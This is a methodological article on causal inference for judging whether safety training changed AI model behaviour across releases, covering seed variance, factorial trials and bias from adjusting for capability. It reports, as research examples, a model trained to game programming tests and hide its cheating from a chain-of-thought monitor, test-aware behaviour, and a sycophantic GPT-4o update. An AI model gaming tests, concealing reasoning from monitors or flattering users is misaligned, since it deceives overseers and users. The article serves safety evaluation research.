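# Estimating the effect of a safety intervention across AI model versions when capability changes too

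## What does it mean to say that a training change altered a model's behaviour?

Companies release new versions of their large language models every few months, and safety researchers compare successive versions to judge whether training meant to make the models safer has worked. A newer version may misbehave less in tests but also be more capable and more often write that it seems to be in a test, as testers found with Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. It is then unclear how much of the improvement the safety training caused.

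This question belongs to causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether an action caused an outcome when the two changed together. Most of its tools come from medicine and the social sciences, where the units are usually people. A trained model is a more unusual unit, and much of the difficulty lies in stating the question exactly.

### How developers make a version

A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to a prompt. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two post-training steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model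 generates its own answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can add safety training at either step, for example through extra examples of refusals or a reward that penalises lying. A deliberate change of this kind, meant to alter behaviour, is a safety intervention.

A release almost always contains more than one such change. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into a single updated model. In April 2025 it shipped an update to GPT-4o that combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. The new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. One of them, a reward based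 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, seems to have helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. If so, the effect of the thumbs-up reward depends on the rest of the training it was combined with.

Even a developer with full access can need months to trace one habit to one cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept rising in later versions. The company traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. This is good evidence of a mechanism but weaker evidence of how much of the rise the reward caused, since OpenAI describes no training run that differed only in lacking it. OpenAI's remedy also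 combined two changes, removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data.

Researchers need a few measured quantities to compare versions. The behaviour rate is the share of test runs in which a model does the thing under study. A model that deceives the user in 60 runs out of 1,000 has a rate of 6%. The test conditions have to stay the same, because changes in how a model is used can change its behaviour rate even when its weights stay the same. For example, mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's live traffic when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, without retraining the model. A capability score measures what the model can do, such as its average on a set of benchmarks. An intermediate variable is anything measured after the intervention that the intervention may have changed and that may also influence the outcome. Examples include the capability score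 and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test.

Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a behavioural shift as a change in a measure of behaviour between successive versions that exceeds a threshold. In their example, a medical model correctly recommends urgent care 80% of the time, then 90% after one intervention, then 20% after another. With a threshold of 50 percentage points, only the second change counts. The definition can establish that behaviour changed, but not what caused the change.

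### Potential outcomes and the total effect

A is 1 if the developer includes the safety intervention and 0 if the developer omits it, with the rest of the training recipe as planned. The potential outcomes are Y(1), the behaviour rate that would result with the intervention, and Y(0), the rate that would result without it. Each training run produces only one of them, so the other is missing data, and most of causal inference consists of ways to fill it in. If the developer did include the intervention, the observed rate equals Y(1). This condition, which Hernán and Robins (2020) call consistency in *Causal Inference*, links the potential outcomes to what people can observe.

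Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) apply this notation to model development in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*. Their treatment is whether a given training stage occurred. Y(0) is the outcome for the model that would exist if the developer had skipped that stage's updates but carried out all the others, and the stage's effect on that particular model is Y(1) − Y(0). They approximate this difference mathematically, without retraining the model.

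The effect on one model is usually less interesting than the effect on average. The total effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over a population. Hernán and Robins insist that an average effect needs a stated population, and in this setting the natural one is the set of training runs that the same recipe could have produced. The effect is "total" because it includes every route from intervention to outcome. If safety data happens to make a model more capable, and the capable model makes fewer harmful mistakes, that counts. If safety data teaches the model to recognise tests and to behave well only there, that counts too, at least when researchers measure the behaviour rate in tests. A large total effect can therefore be real and still not be the thing anybody wanted.

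Now compare two releases. Take an old version without the intervention and a new one with it, and add subscripts for the two recipes. The observed difference splits in two:

Y_new(1) − Y_old(0) = [Y_new(1) − Y_new(0)] + [Y_new(0) − Y_old(0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the safety intervention within the new recipe, and the second is the effect of everything else that changed. Suppose the old version misbehaves in 12% of runs and the new one in 5%, a fall of 7 percentage points. If the new recipe without its safety data would have given 6%, the safety data accounts for 1 point of the fall and the other changes for 6. If it would have given 20%, because the new model is better at finding opportunities to cheat, the safety data removed 15 points and the other changes added 8. The two observed rates are consistent with both cases, so they can't separate the two effects. Neither case determines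 the effect of adding the same safety data to the old recipe, which could be different again if the ingredients interact, as OpenAI suspects they did in GPT-4o.

### Drawing the causes

A causal graph helps to keep such stories apart. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another records the assumption that the first affects the second. A small graph for this problem has four points and six arrows:

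- base model → safety training, capability and behaviour
- safety training → capability and behaviour
- capability → behaviour

A developer may write more safety data for a stronger base model, and the base model also affects what the finished version can do and how it acts. Safety training may add or remove some capability, and a model that can solve a task may fake the result less often.

A path is any route along the arrows, in either direction, that visits no point twice. On the path safety training → capability → behaviour, all the arrows point the same way, so the path carries part of the effect and capability is a mediator. On the path safety training ← base model → behaviour, the base model is a confounder because it is a common cause of the intervention and the outcome. This path creates an association that the intervention did not produce. In an example from Hernán and Robins, people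 who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than others because smoking leads to both, so taking away the lighters would not prevent any cancers.

The remaining term is "collider", a variable where two arrowheads on a path meet. Capability is a collider on the path safety training → capability ← base model. A collider blocks association along its path unless it is held constant. Hernán and Robins give the example of a gene variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease and are otherwise unrelated. In the whole population, knowing who has the variant does not help to predict who smokes. Among heart patients it does, because a patient without the variant probably has some other cause of the disease and is therefore more likely to be a smoker. Capability is thus a mediator on one path and a collider on another, which is why comparing only equally capable versions can mislead.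 Statisticians call such variables "post-treatment", meaning that they come after the intervention and may be affected by it.

The strongest assumptions in a graph come from the arrows its author leaves out. *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains that a missing arrow amounts to an assumption that one variable does not cause the other. The graph above has every arrow that its four points allow, so it makes no assumptions of this kind, but it may leave out points that belong in it. For example, a new batch of coding data that raised capability and also changed behaviour would belong in the graph, even if nobody outside the company knew about the batch.

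### One name, several treatments

All of this assumes that "safety training" refers to a single treatment. Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem with the question of whether gaining 20 kg kills people. A person's weight changes through diet, exercise and other means, which affect the heart differently, so a gain of 20 kg has no single outcome. Taking a particular weight-loss pill is a much better defined treatment. "Being the new version" has the same problem as gaining 20 kg. The model's weights are definite, but the release combines several changes, and its effect is that of all of them together.

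The looser label "safety training" also covers different interventions. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss surgery, where results depend on the surgeon. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome under version k of treatment a. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, a condition they call treatment variation irrelevance, the ambiguity doesn't affect the estimate. The condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. If it fails, surgery still has an overall effect, averaged over the surgeons patients would actually get, but a hospital with other surgeons should expect a different average effect. Likewise, if a developer used refusal examples in two releases and a new reward signal in three, the average effect of "safety training" over the five would describe that mix and might poorly predict the effect in a sixth.

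Some schools of causal inference are less strict. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes the structural causal model framework, in which a variable counts as a cause if other variables respond to it, even if nobody specifies the manipulation that would set it. On that view, "greater capability reduced the misbehaviour" is a valid causal claim. Hernán and Robins would first ask how the developer raised capability, since more computing power and better coding data might affect behaviour differently. The stricter view looks more useful for deciding what to train next, because a developer can only choose a particular change.

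The compound treatment problem also arises when researchers edit prompts. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) examines experiments that change one detail of a prompt to see whether the model's answer changes. Switching the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed the answer 14.9% of the time, while merely rewording a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time. Chance can explain the difference, so the result doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. Every gender edit also alters the wording, so its effect has to be compared with that of a harmless edit. The same logic applies to training, where the nearest equivalent of a harmless edit is to run the same recipe again.

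### Two versions are two training outcomes

Rerunning a training recipe should give nearly the same model. Two runs usually differ in the random seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training. In fine-tuning, these are the order of the training batches and the starting values of parameters (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). Hardly anyone would include the seed in the definition of a safety intervention. It seems as irrelevant as the direction in which someone jogs round a park. Hernán and Robins use that example to illustrate a detail that experts feel free to ignore, but they add that the experts could be wrong.

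Changing only the random seed used in fine-tuning often changes a model's safety score. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds, and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap is randomness in how a model words its answers, which they measured separately by repeating the test on one unchanged model. But scores still differed between seeds at a setting that removes this randomness.

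This matters for how much two releases can reveal. Go back to the invented rates of 12% and 5%, and suppose they rest on 10,000 independent answers from each version. The margin of error on the 7-point gap is then about 0.8 points either way, which is excellent if the question is whether these two sets of weights behave differently. Someone choosing which of the two to deploy needs nothing more. A claim about the *training* is a claim about what the two recipes tend to produce, and there the sample consists of one run of each. With m training runs per recipe, n answers per run, a behaviour rate near p and a standard deviation of σ between runs of the same recipe, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

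2σ²/m + 2p(1 − p)/(mn)

Collecting more answers shrinks only the second term. If σ were 3 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, and two recipes with identical average behaviour would show a gap of 7 points or more about one time in ten. Collecting a million answers from each version would barely change that probability.

The size of σ depends on the behaviour and the training recipe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models with the same safety procedure and measured how often each failed to refuse prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The choice of pretraining data explained about half of the variance between models, with a wide interval of 12% to 70%, and the pretraining run and post-training seed explained the rest. *Thinking in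 a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between seeds when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model exceeded the effect of every change to data or recipe tested, yet the language and length of the model's written reasoning barely changed across the same seeds. So a comparison of single runs may be quite reliable for some behaviours but nearly worthless for others.

With one run per recipe, we cannot tell which case applies, because a single run contains no information about σ. Three runs still leave σ very uncertain. The 35-billion-parameter study ran three seeds and estimated σ at 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Most studies of large models have fewer than three runs, since each extra seed requires repeating the fine-tuning.

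## What experiment would isolate the effect of one training change?

The most direct way to learn what a safety intervention does is to train the model with and without it, then compare the results. Ideally, this is a randomised trial with training runs as the subjects.

### The ideal trial

The developer starts from one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, at the point where the safety intervention would begin. Every run in the trial continues from a copy of this checkpoint, which is called forking. The copy includes the optimiser state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight. Because all runs share one history, differences between base models can't explain later differences in behaviour.

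The developer next chooses random seeds for, say, ten training runs and randomly assigns five of the runs to get the intervention. The other five form the control arm and follow the same recipe without the intervention. After training, the developer tests all ten models on the same items, calculates each run's behaviour rate, and subtracts the control arm's average rate from the intervention arm's.

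Adding 10,000 safety examples to one arm also makes its training longer. If the control arm gets 10,000 ordinary examples instead, the trial measures the effect of safety examples relative to ordinary ones. If the control arm gets nothing extra, the result includes the effect of more training of any kind. Either comparison is legitimate, but the results may differ, so the developer should choose one in advance. The developer should not hold fixed anything the intervention might change, such as capability. Training both arms until they reach the same benchmark score, or testing only the most capable run from each, would change what the trial measures.

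The models should be tested on the same items because some items elicit far more misbehavior than others, and those differences cancel when the items are shared. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes one way to do this, in which different models continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same points. When a task involves tools, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, so the tested model can get a plausible reply even if it acts differently from the model in the original conversation.

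With A = 1 for runs that get the intervention, the argument that this trial identifies the total effect takes two steps:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

The first step uses the consistency condition. The second holds because chance alone decided which runs got the intervention, so the two arms have the same potential outcomes on average. In the causal graph, forking makes the base model a constant and random assignment removes every arrow into safety training, so no confounding path remains.

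The intervention can still affect the outcome by changing capability. The developer should not adjust for capability, because doing so would remove that part of the total effect. Estimating how much of the effect would remain at equal capability requires further assumptions or a trial that splits the intervention into components.

Unlike a medical trial, a computer experiment can also give the same subject both treatments. The developer can run every seed in both arms and compare the pairs. If two runs that share a seed have correlation ρ, and σ is again the standard deviation between runs of one recipe, the training-noise part of the variance with m pairs falls from 2σ²/m to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/m. But ρ may be small. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point with the same data in the same order and still got different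 results, which they attribute to noise from spreading the work across many processors. Random assignment is worth keeping even with pairs, for example by drawing lots for which run of each pair goes first, because it guards against bias from a software update halfway through the trial.

### Observing a training set and choosing one

Comparing many existing models, some of which happen to have had more safety data than others, may not be an adequate substitute for the trial. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent approach in a setting they fully controlled. They wanted to know how many examples of a task a language model needs to learn it. Their training data came from probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that produce strings of symbols by moving at random from state to state.

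The usual method is to generate many training sets, count how often the task appears in each, and plot the trained models' performance against the count. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared this with a sampling method that forces the count to a chosen value, whichever machine generates the data. Write a for the machine, N for the count and M for the trained model's performance. In simplified form, the two methods estimate

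- observing the count: E[M | N] = Σₐ E[M | N, a] P(a | N)
- setting the count: E[M | do(N)] = Σₐ E[M | N, a] P(a)

where "do" marks a value that the researcher sets. The only difference is the last term. When researchers merely observe the count, machines that naturally produce N examples get extra weight, and those machines may be easier or harder to learn for other reasons.

The two methods gave different answers in all three of the study's settings. In one, which used a large sample of machines with dozens of states, the trend reversed. Machines that rarely produce a task tend to have other structural features that affect how well a model learns it. These are toy languages, so we can infer little about real models from the size of the error. But the study shows that the error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion, even with many trained models and an exact count of the relevant data.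 Real developers don't choose how much safety data to use at random, which leaves more room for this kind of confounding.

### Two changes at once

A trial of one change gives its effect only in the recipe that surrounds it. An invented example has two changes, capability training and safety training. The old release has neither and the new release has both. Suppose the developer trains all four combinations many times each, a layout called a 2×2 factorial design, and finds these average rates of misbehaviour:

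| | No safety training | Safety training | Effect of safety training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capability training | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Capability training | 26% | 14% | −12 points |
| Effect of capability training | +6 points | +2 points | |

The misbehaviour rate fell from 20% to 14% between the two releases, a drop of 6 percentage points. That drop understates the effect of the safety training, which lowered the rate by 8 points without capability training and by 12 points with it.

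The 4-point difference between those two effects is an interaction, meaning the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. Perhaps capability training teaches the model new ways to cheat and safety training removes most of them. Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. Safety training removes 40% of the misbehaviour in the first row and 46% in the second, so its proportional effect is nearly the same in both.

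Because the two changes interact, there is no unique way to divide the −6 points between them. If we add safety training to the old recipe first, safety accounts for −8 points and capability for +2. If we add capability training first, capability accounts for +6 and safety for −12. Averaging over the two orders gives −10 for safety and +4 for capability, which are called Shapley values in game theory.

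The average is a reasonable way to divide credit, but no two models in the table differ by 10 points because of safety training. A developer deciding whether to drop the safety training from the new release should use −12, and one deciding whether to add it to the old release should use −8.

The order here is the order in which an analyst adds up the changes, not the order in which a developer carries out the training. Safety training followed by capability training might produce a different model from the reverse, since later training can partly overwrite earlier training. The table assumes one fixed training sequence, and testing the other would require a fifth recipe.

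Machine learning researchers more often run ablations, removing one component at a time from the full recipe. In the example, ablations would give −12 for safety training and +2 for capability training, which add up to −10, although the two changes together produced −6. Adding each change separately to the old recipe gives −8 and +6, or −2 in total. Each number correctly measures the effect of one change to a particular recipe, but neither set adds up to the release difference. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, where each change looked beneficial alone, is a warning about the second approach in particular.

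A full factorial design avoids this problem, but k changes require 2ᵏ recipes, which is 32 for five changes and 1,024 for ten. Developers can train only a well-chosen fraction of them if they assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. In a 2×2 design with m runs per recipe, and enough test items to ignore sampling error, the standard error is σ/√m for the average effect of safety training and 2σ/√m for the interaction, where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. If σ is 3 points and m is 3, the standard errors are 1.7 and 3.5 points, so the average effect of −10 would be clear but the interaction of −4 would be too small to distinguish from noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of that size at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 18 runs per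 recipe, or 72 in total.

### Retraining in practice

Nadkarni and colleagues came close to the ideal trial for pretraining data. They used the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The researchers went back to an early checkpoint, edited the next batch of data, and retrained for 150 to 500 steps. They kept the optimiser state, the learning rate and the order of the remaining documents, and ran each condition three to five times.

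One experiment studied facts that the model had just learned, such as the capital of France. Replacing the documents that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either term stopped the learning completely. This changed 17% to 44% of the batch, which could have harmed the model in general, but accuracy on all the other facts hardly moved, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

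The experiment closest to a safety intervention dealt with gender bias. The models were better at working out who a pronoun referred to when its gender matched the stereotype for a profession. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned the relevant professions, and the gap shrank in both models.

In a third experiment, they replaced documents that a keyword search had matched to exam questions. The smaller model's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 89.8% when the training was rerun without edits to 48.3% with the replacements, with standard deviations between runs of about 2 points. The researchers had selected questions that the original run answered correctly, so its score on them was 100% by construction. In the unedited reruns, accuracy on the selected questions was between 78% and 90%, depending on the model and the question set, evidently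 because the original run had got some of them right by luck. Comparing the edited runs with the original run would have overstated the effect by 10 to 22 points, so a trial needs a retrained control arm even when the unedited model already exists.

Nadkarni and colleagues tested the models immediately after the edited batch. Their results show the effect of the data at that point, but not whether the rest of pretraining would have erased it.

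Most safety interventions come later, in post-training, where before-and-after comparisons are common. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) studied a reward meant to make a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, more useful to a monitor that reads it. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to game programming tests and hide this from the monitor. It cheated in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After further training with the reward and a limit on how far the outputs could drift, cheating averaged 26.6% over five seeds and the monitor caught 37.4% of it. Without the limit, cheating averaged 10.7% over three seeds and the monitor caught 54.5% of it, but the monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of non-cheating solutions, compared with 3.9% with the limit.

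The fall in cheating from 86.3% to 26.6% is far too large to be explained by variation between seeds. But almost any further training might have reduced cheating, since the researchers deliberately picked a bad starting point. Testing this requires a control arm that continues training from the same checkpoint without the new reward. The comparison between the two methods avoids this problem because both started from the same model, but it is noisy. The reported standard errors imply a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 13 points for one method and 6.5 for the other. The 16-point gap between their averages is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with so few runs.

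The monitor's improvement is also hard to interpret. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training can help a monitor. The model may behave as before but reveal more of its strategy, or it may switch to different behaviour that comes with different reasoning. Since most of the cheating disappeared, the 37.4% was measured on a different and much smaller set of cheats than the 1.4%. Both ways count towards the total effect, but a developer couldn't tell from those two figures whether the model had become more open about the same behaviour.

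### Choosing what to measure

Even a perfectly randomised trial can give an ambiguous result if researchers haven't settled on a measure. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write more informative reasoning, using three methods that started from the same checkpoint. They tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that something added to a prompt, such as a suggested answer, had influenced the model. But the model might have given the same answer without the suggestion. Comparing separate samples with and without it shows how often the answer appears in each condition, but not which individual answers the suggestion caused.

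Fu and colleagues therefore calculated an upper and a lower bound on the share of caused answers that the monitor detects. For one 4-billion-parameter model on one task, training raised the score based on the upper bound by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.22 points. Both scores came from the same samples, so running more seeds would not resolve the disagreement.

The same limit applies to the training trial. A fall in misbehaviour from 26% to 14% could mean that safety training prevented 12 percentage points of misbehaviour and created none, or prevented 20 and created 8 on other test items. Results for each item would help distinguish these cases, which is another reason to use shared items.

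Training may also change behaviour that nobody thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for such changes. The original and the altered model answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two models differ. Another language model then scores new answers against the description without being told which model wrote them. The researchers keep a description only if these scores separate the two models after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

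As a check, researchers gave a model one of 36 personalities through hidden instructions. The search identified the personality in every run, even from prompts about other subjects. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On a set of personality questions, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test, against 41 for a much narrower edit to a model's knowledge. On a different set of prompts, more differences passed for the edit (37 of 50) than for the reasoning training (about 25 of 50). The number of side effects found depends on which prompts researchers use, so it is a poor measure of how much an intervention changed.

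The search also compares single finished models, so another run of the same training might not reproduce the differences it finds. In the ideal trial, researchers could run the search on two control-arm models to learn how many differences come from the random seed alone.

### Cost, seeds and scale

Forking takes much less compute per trial, because the developer repeats only the training after the fork. However, the result holds for only one checkpoint, and another base model may respond differently. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining data had an influence in small models, which is a reason to fork from more than one base model where possible.

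The number of seeds limits what a trial can establish, however large the effect. Suppose each arm has three runs, and every run with the safety intervention shows less misbehavior than every control run. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and two of them separate the runs this cleanly, one in each direction. If the intervention had no effect, chance would produce such a result one time in ten. With four runs per arm, the probability falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%. Researchers can get smaller p-values from three runs per arm by assuming that results follow a bell curve, but three runs are too few to check that assumption.

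Since few developers could afford 72 runs of a frontier model, most of this evidence will come from small models. The results of Nadkarni and colleagues suggest caution in applying it to larger ones. Replacing the documents matched by keyword search lowered accuracy in both of their models on all three question sets, but the size of the loss varied. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the smaller model lost 13.8 points and the larger lost 38.0. On the science questions, the smaller lost 41.5 and the larger lost 30.0. The selected questions and edited batches also differed between the models, so scale may not fully explain the difference. Still, a developer who had only the smaller model's figures would have predicted the larger model's losses badly.

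Evidence from frontier models is harder to classify. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. It measures two admittedly imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor: how well the model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI concludes that unwritten reasoning improves with some architectural changes and with lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a base model predicts text). Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

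OpenAI's summary describes reinforcement learning, model-generated data, architecture and perplexity as causes, but it mentions no control arm, so its wording alone doesn't establish that any of these effects was isolated in a controlled experiment. Some of the four are also easier to test than others. A developer can fork a checkpoint and include or omit reinforcement learning or a batch of model-generated data, and can train two architectures on identical text. Nobody can set perplexity directly, and, as with capability, its effect may depend on how the developer changes it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) describes the link as a strong correlation, which seems the safer reading. According to the Russian business publication Инк, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and a comparison between those releases would mix all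 four factors.

Even the direction of an effect may not carry over from one generation of models to the next. OpenAI had earlier found that models' control over their written reasoning fell quickly as post-training increased. The newer study found that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, can increase that control. The two findings may be compatible, since "more post-training" covers many treatments, but a forecast based on the earlier one could easily have gotten the direction wrong.

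## Which variables should be adjusted for, and why not simply capability?

Few developers will pay for dozens of retraining runs, but most already have records of past versions that show whether each one had a safety intervention, how capable it was and how often it misbehaved. It is tempting to fit a regression to such records:

behaviour rate = a + b × intervention + c × capability score

When capability is adjusted for, b leaves out any part of the intervention's total effect that runs through capability. It also usually differs from the effect at equal capability. An analyst would still read it as that effect, which seems fair because safety training shouldn't get credit for an improvement that came from a smarter model.

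### What the regression estimates

To give the regression its best chance, suppose the developer assigned the intervention at random, so that nothing confounds it. Let A be 1 for versions with the intervention and 0 for the others, C the capability score, and Y the rate of some misbehaviour in percentage points. U is a cause that nobody measured, such as the quality of the rest of the training data. An invented model of how they relate is

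C = αA + U + e

Y = δA + βC + γU + e′

where e and e′ are random noise, unrelated to each other and to A and U. The intervention adds α to capability. Each unit of capability adds β points of misbehaviour, and each unit of data quality adds γ. The direct effect, δ, covers every route from the intervention to behaviour that avoids capability. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Y = (δ + αβ)A + (β + γ)U + βe + e′

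Since A is random, it is unrelated to the other terms on the right. The plain difference between versions with and without the intervention therefore estimates the total effect, δ + αβ.

The regression instead compares versions that have the same C, and among those versions U is no longer unrelated to A. By the first equation, U + e = C − αA. The score and the intervention together reveal the sum of data quality and noise, and the best linear guess at U is a fixed share of that sum:

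λ(C − αA), where λ = Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(e))

Putting this guess in place of U in the second equation gives the fitted regression:

(δ − γλα)A + (β + γλ)C

If α = 1, β = 2, γ = −6, δ = −4 and λ = 0.5, the total effect is −4 + 2 = −2 points and the direct effect is −4 points. The regression's coefficient on the intervention is −4 + 3 = −1, which equals neither effect.

The extra 3 points come from comparing versions that differ in data quality. Suppose two versions have the same score but only one had the intervention. The intervention added one unit to that version's score, so data quality and noise together must have contributed one unit less than in the other version. On average, half of that difference is due to lower data quality, which adds 3 points of misbehaviour. The regression wrongly includes those points in its estimate of the intervention's effect.

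The error can be large enough to reverse the sign. If γ were −10, the total effect would still be −2 but the coefficient would be +1, so a helpful intervention would look harmful. Adding more versions to the data would not shrink this error.

The coefficient on capability is wrong too. It comes out at 2 − 3 = −1, so greater capability seems to reduce misbehaviour when it actually increases it. *Complete Graphical Characterization and Construction of Adjustment Sets* (Perković, Textor and colleagues, 2016) mentions a related mistake, the "Table 2 fallacy" of reading every coefficient in a regression table as the same kind of effect. The errors in the two coefficients are linked. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (Shimokawa, 2025) proves that in linear models with a randomised treatment and one post-treatment variable, the error in the treatment's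 coefficient is minus the error in the other coefficient, multiplied by the treatment's effect on that variable. Here that is −(−3) × 1 = 3.

### Blocking one path and opening another

Adjusting for capability blocks the path intervention → capability → behaviour, which is part of the total effect. It also opens the path intervention → capability ← data quality → behaviour, where capability is a collider. Removing one arrow at a time from the example separates these faults:

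| | Total effect | Direct effect | Adjusted coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All arrows present | −2 | −4 | −1 |
| Data quality does not affect behaviour directly (γ = 0) | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Capability does not affect behaviour (β = 0) | −4 | −4 | −1 |
| The intervention does not affect capability (α = 0) | −4 | −4 | −4 |

When γ is zero, the regression correctly gives the direct effect, which is useful even though it isn't the total effect. When β is zero, none of the effect runs through capability, but adjusting for capability still puts the estimate off by 3 points. The adjustment is safe for the total effect, whatever the other values are, only when the intervention leaves capability unchanged.

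Statisticians have warned about this since at least Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, but the practice remains common. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental studies that three leading political science journals published between 2012 and 2014. In 35 of them, researchers adjusted for a post-treatment variable or used one to select their data. In nine, the article's own results showed that the treatment had changed that variable.

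Montgomery and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how much this can matter. About 1,200 people read a short biography of Allison Eid, who was then a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court, and rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. A randomly chosen group also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Most participants leaned Democratic, and this information lowered Eid's support by 0.21 points.

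The researchers then adjusted for how far each participant thought Eid's politics were from their own, and the estimate shrank to −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect appeared to be +0.26 among participants who placed her within one step of themselves on a seven-point scale, and −0.46 among everyone else. Both subgroup estimates were biased, even though they were highly significant.

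The sentence about Trump made Eid seem about one point more conservative, so people who felt close to her after reading it were more conservative than people who felt close to her without it (4.6 against 3.7 on the seven-point scale), even though all of them had stated their politics before the experiment began. Selecting people by how close they felt to her undid the balance that randomisation had created. An analyst makes the same mistake by sorting model versions into "more capable" and "less capable" by their final scores and then estimating the effect of safety training within each group.

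### Counting only the correct answers

Selection is easier to overlook when it happens inside a test. Some evaluations analyse only the questions a model answered correctly, perhaps because a wrong answer makes its reasoning hard to interpret. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) measured how this selection affects tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

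Pan and Pan gave models arithmetic problems made of linked operations, then changed one intermediate value and checked whether the final answer changed as it should. A program calculated the right answer to each edited problem, so they could score the response even when the model had got the original problem wrong.

In their notation, which differs from that of the regression above, A is 1 if the model responded correctly to the edit, and C is 1 if it had solved the original problem. Counting only solved problems changes the average response by

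E[A | C = 1] − E[A] = E[AC]/P(C = 1) − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

This is algebra and requires no causal assumptions. The restriction makes no difference if A and C are uncorrelated or if the model solves every problem.

In the main run, the model GLM-5.3 attempted 1,000 problems and solved 515. It responded correctly to the edit in 299 of the solved problems (58.1%) and in 507 of all 1,000 (50.7%). Restricting the test to solved problems therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points. Three other models, tested on smaller samples, had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points. The confidence intervals for the first two include zero.

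Some of the gap is associated with difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the problems that had one editable operation and 30% of those that had eleven, so the solved problems were shorter on average. It also responded correctly to 92% of edits in the one-operation problems, far more than in the longer ones. Variation in the number of operations accounts for 42.8% of the gap, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the gap difficulty caused, and a different measure of difficulty gives 26.6% for the same data. The rest of the gap is unexplained. Pan and Pan considered a collider as an explanation, since a model can reach a correct answer through either its written reasoning or a shortcut, but they detected no shortcuts in the main runs.

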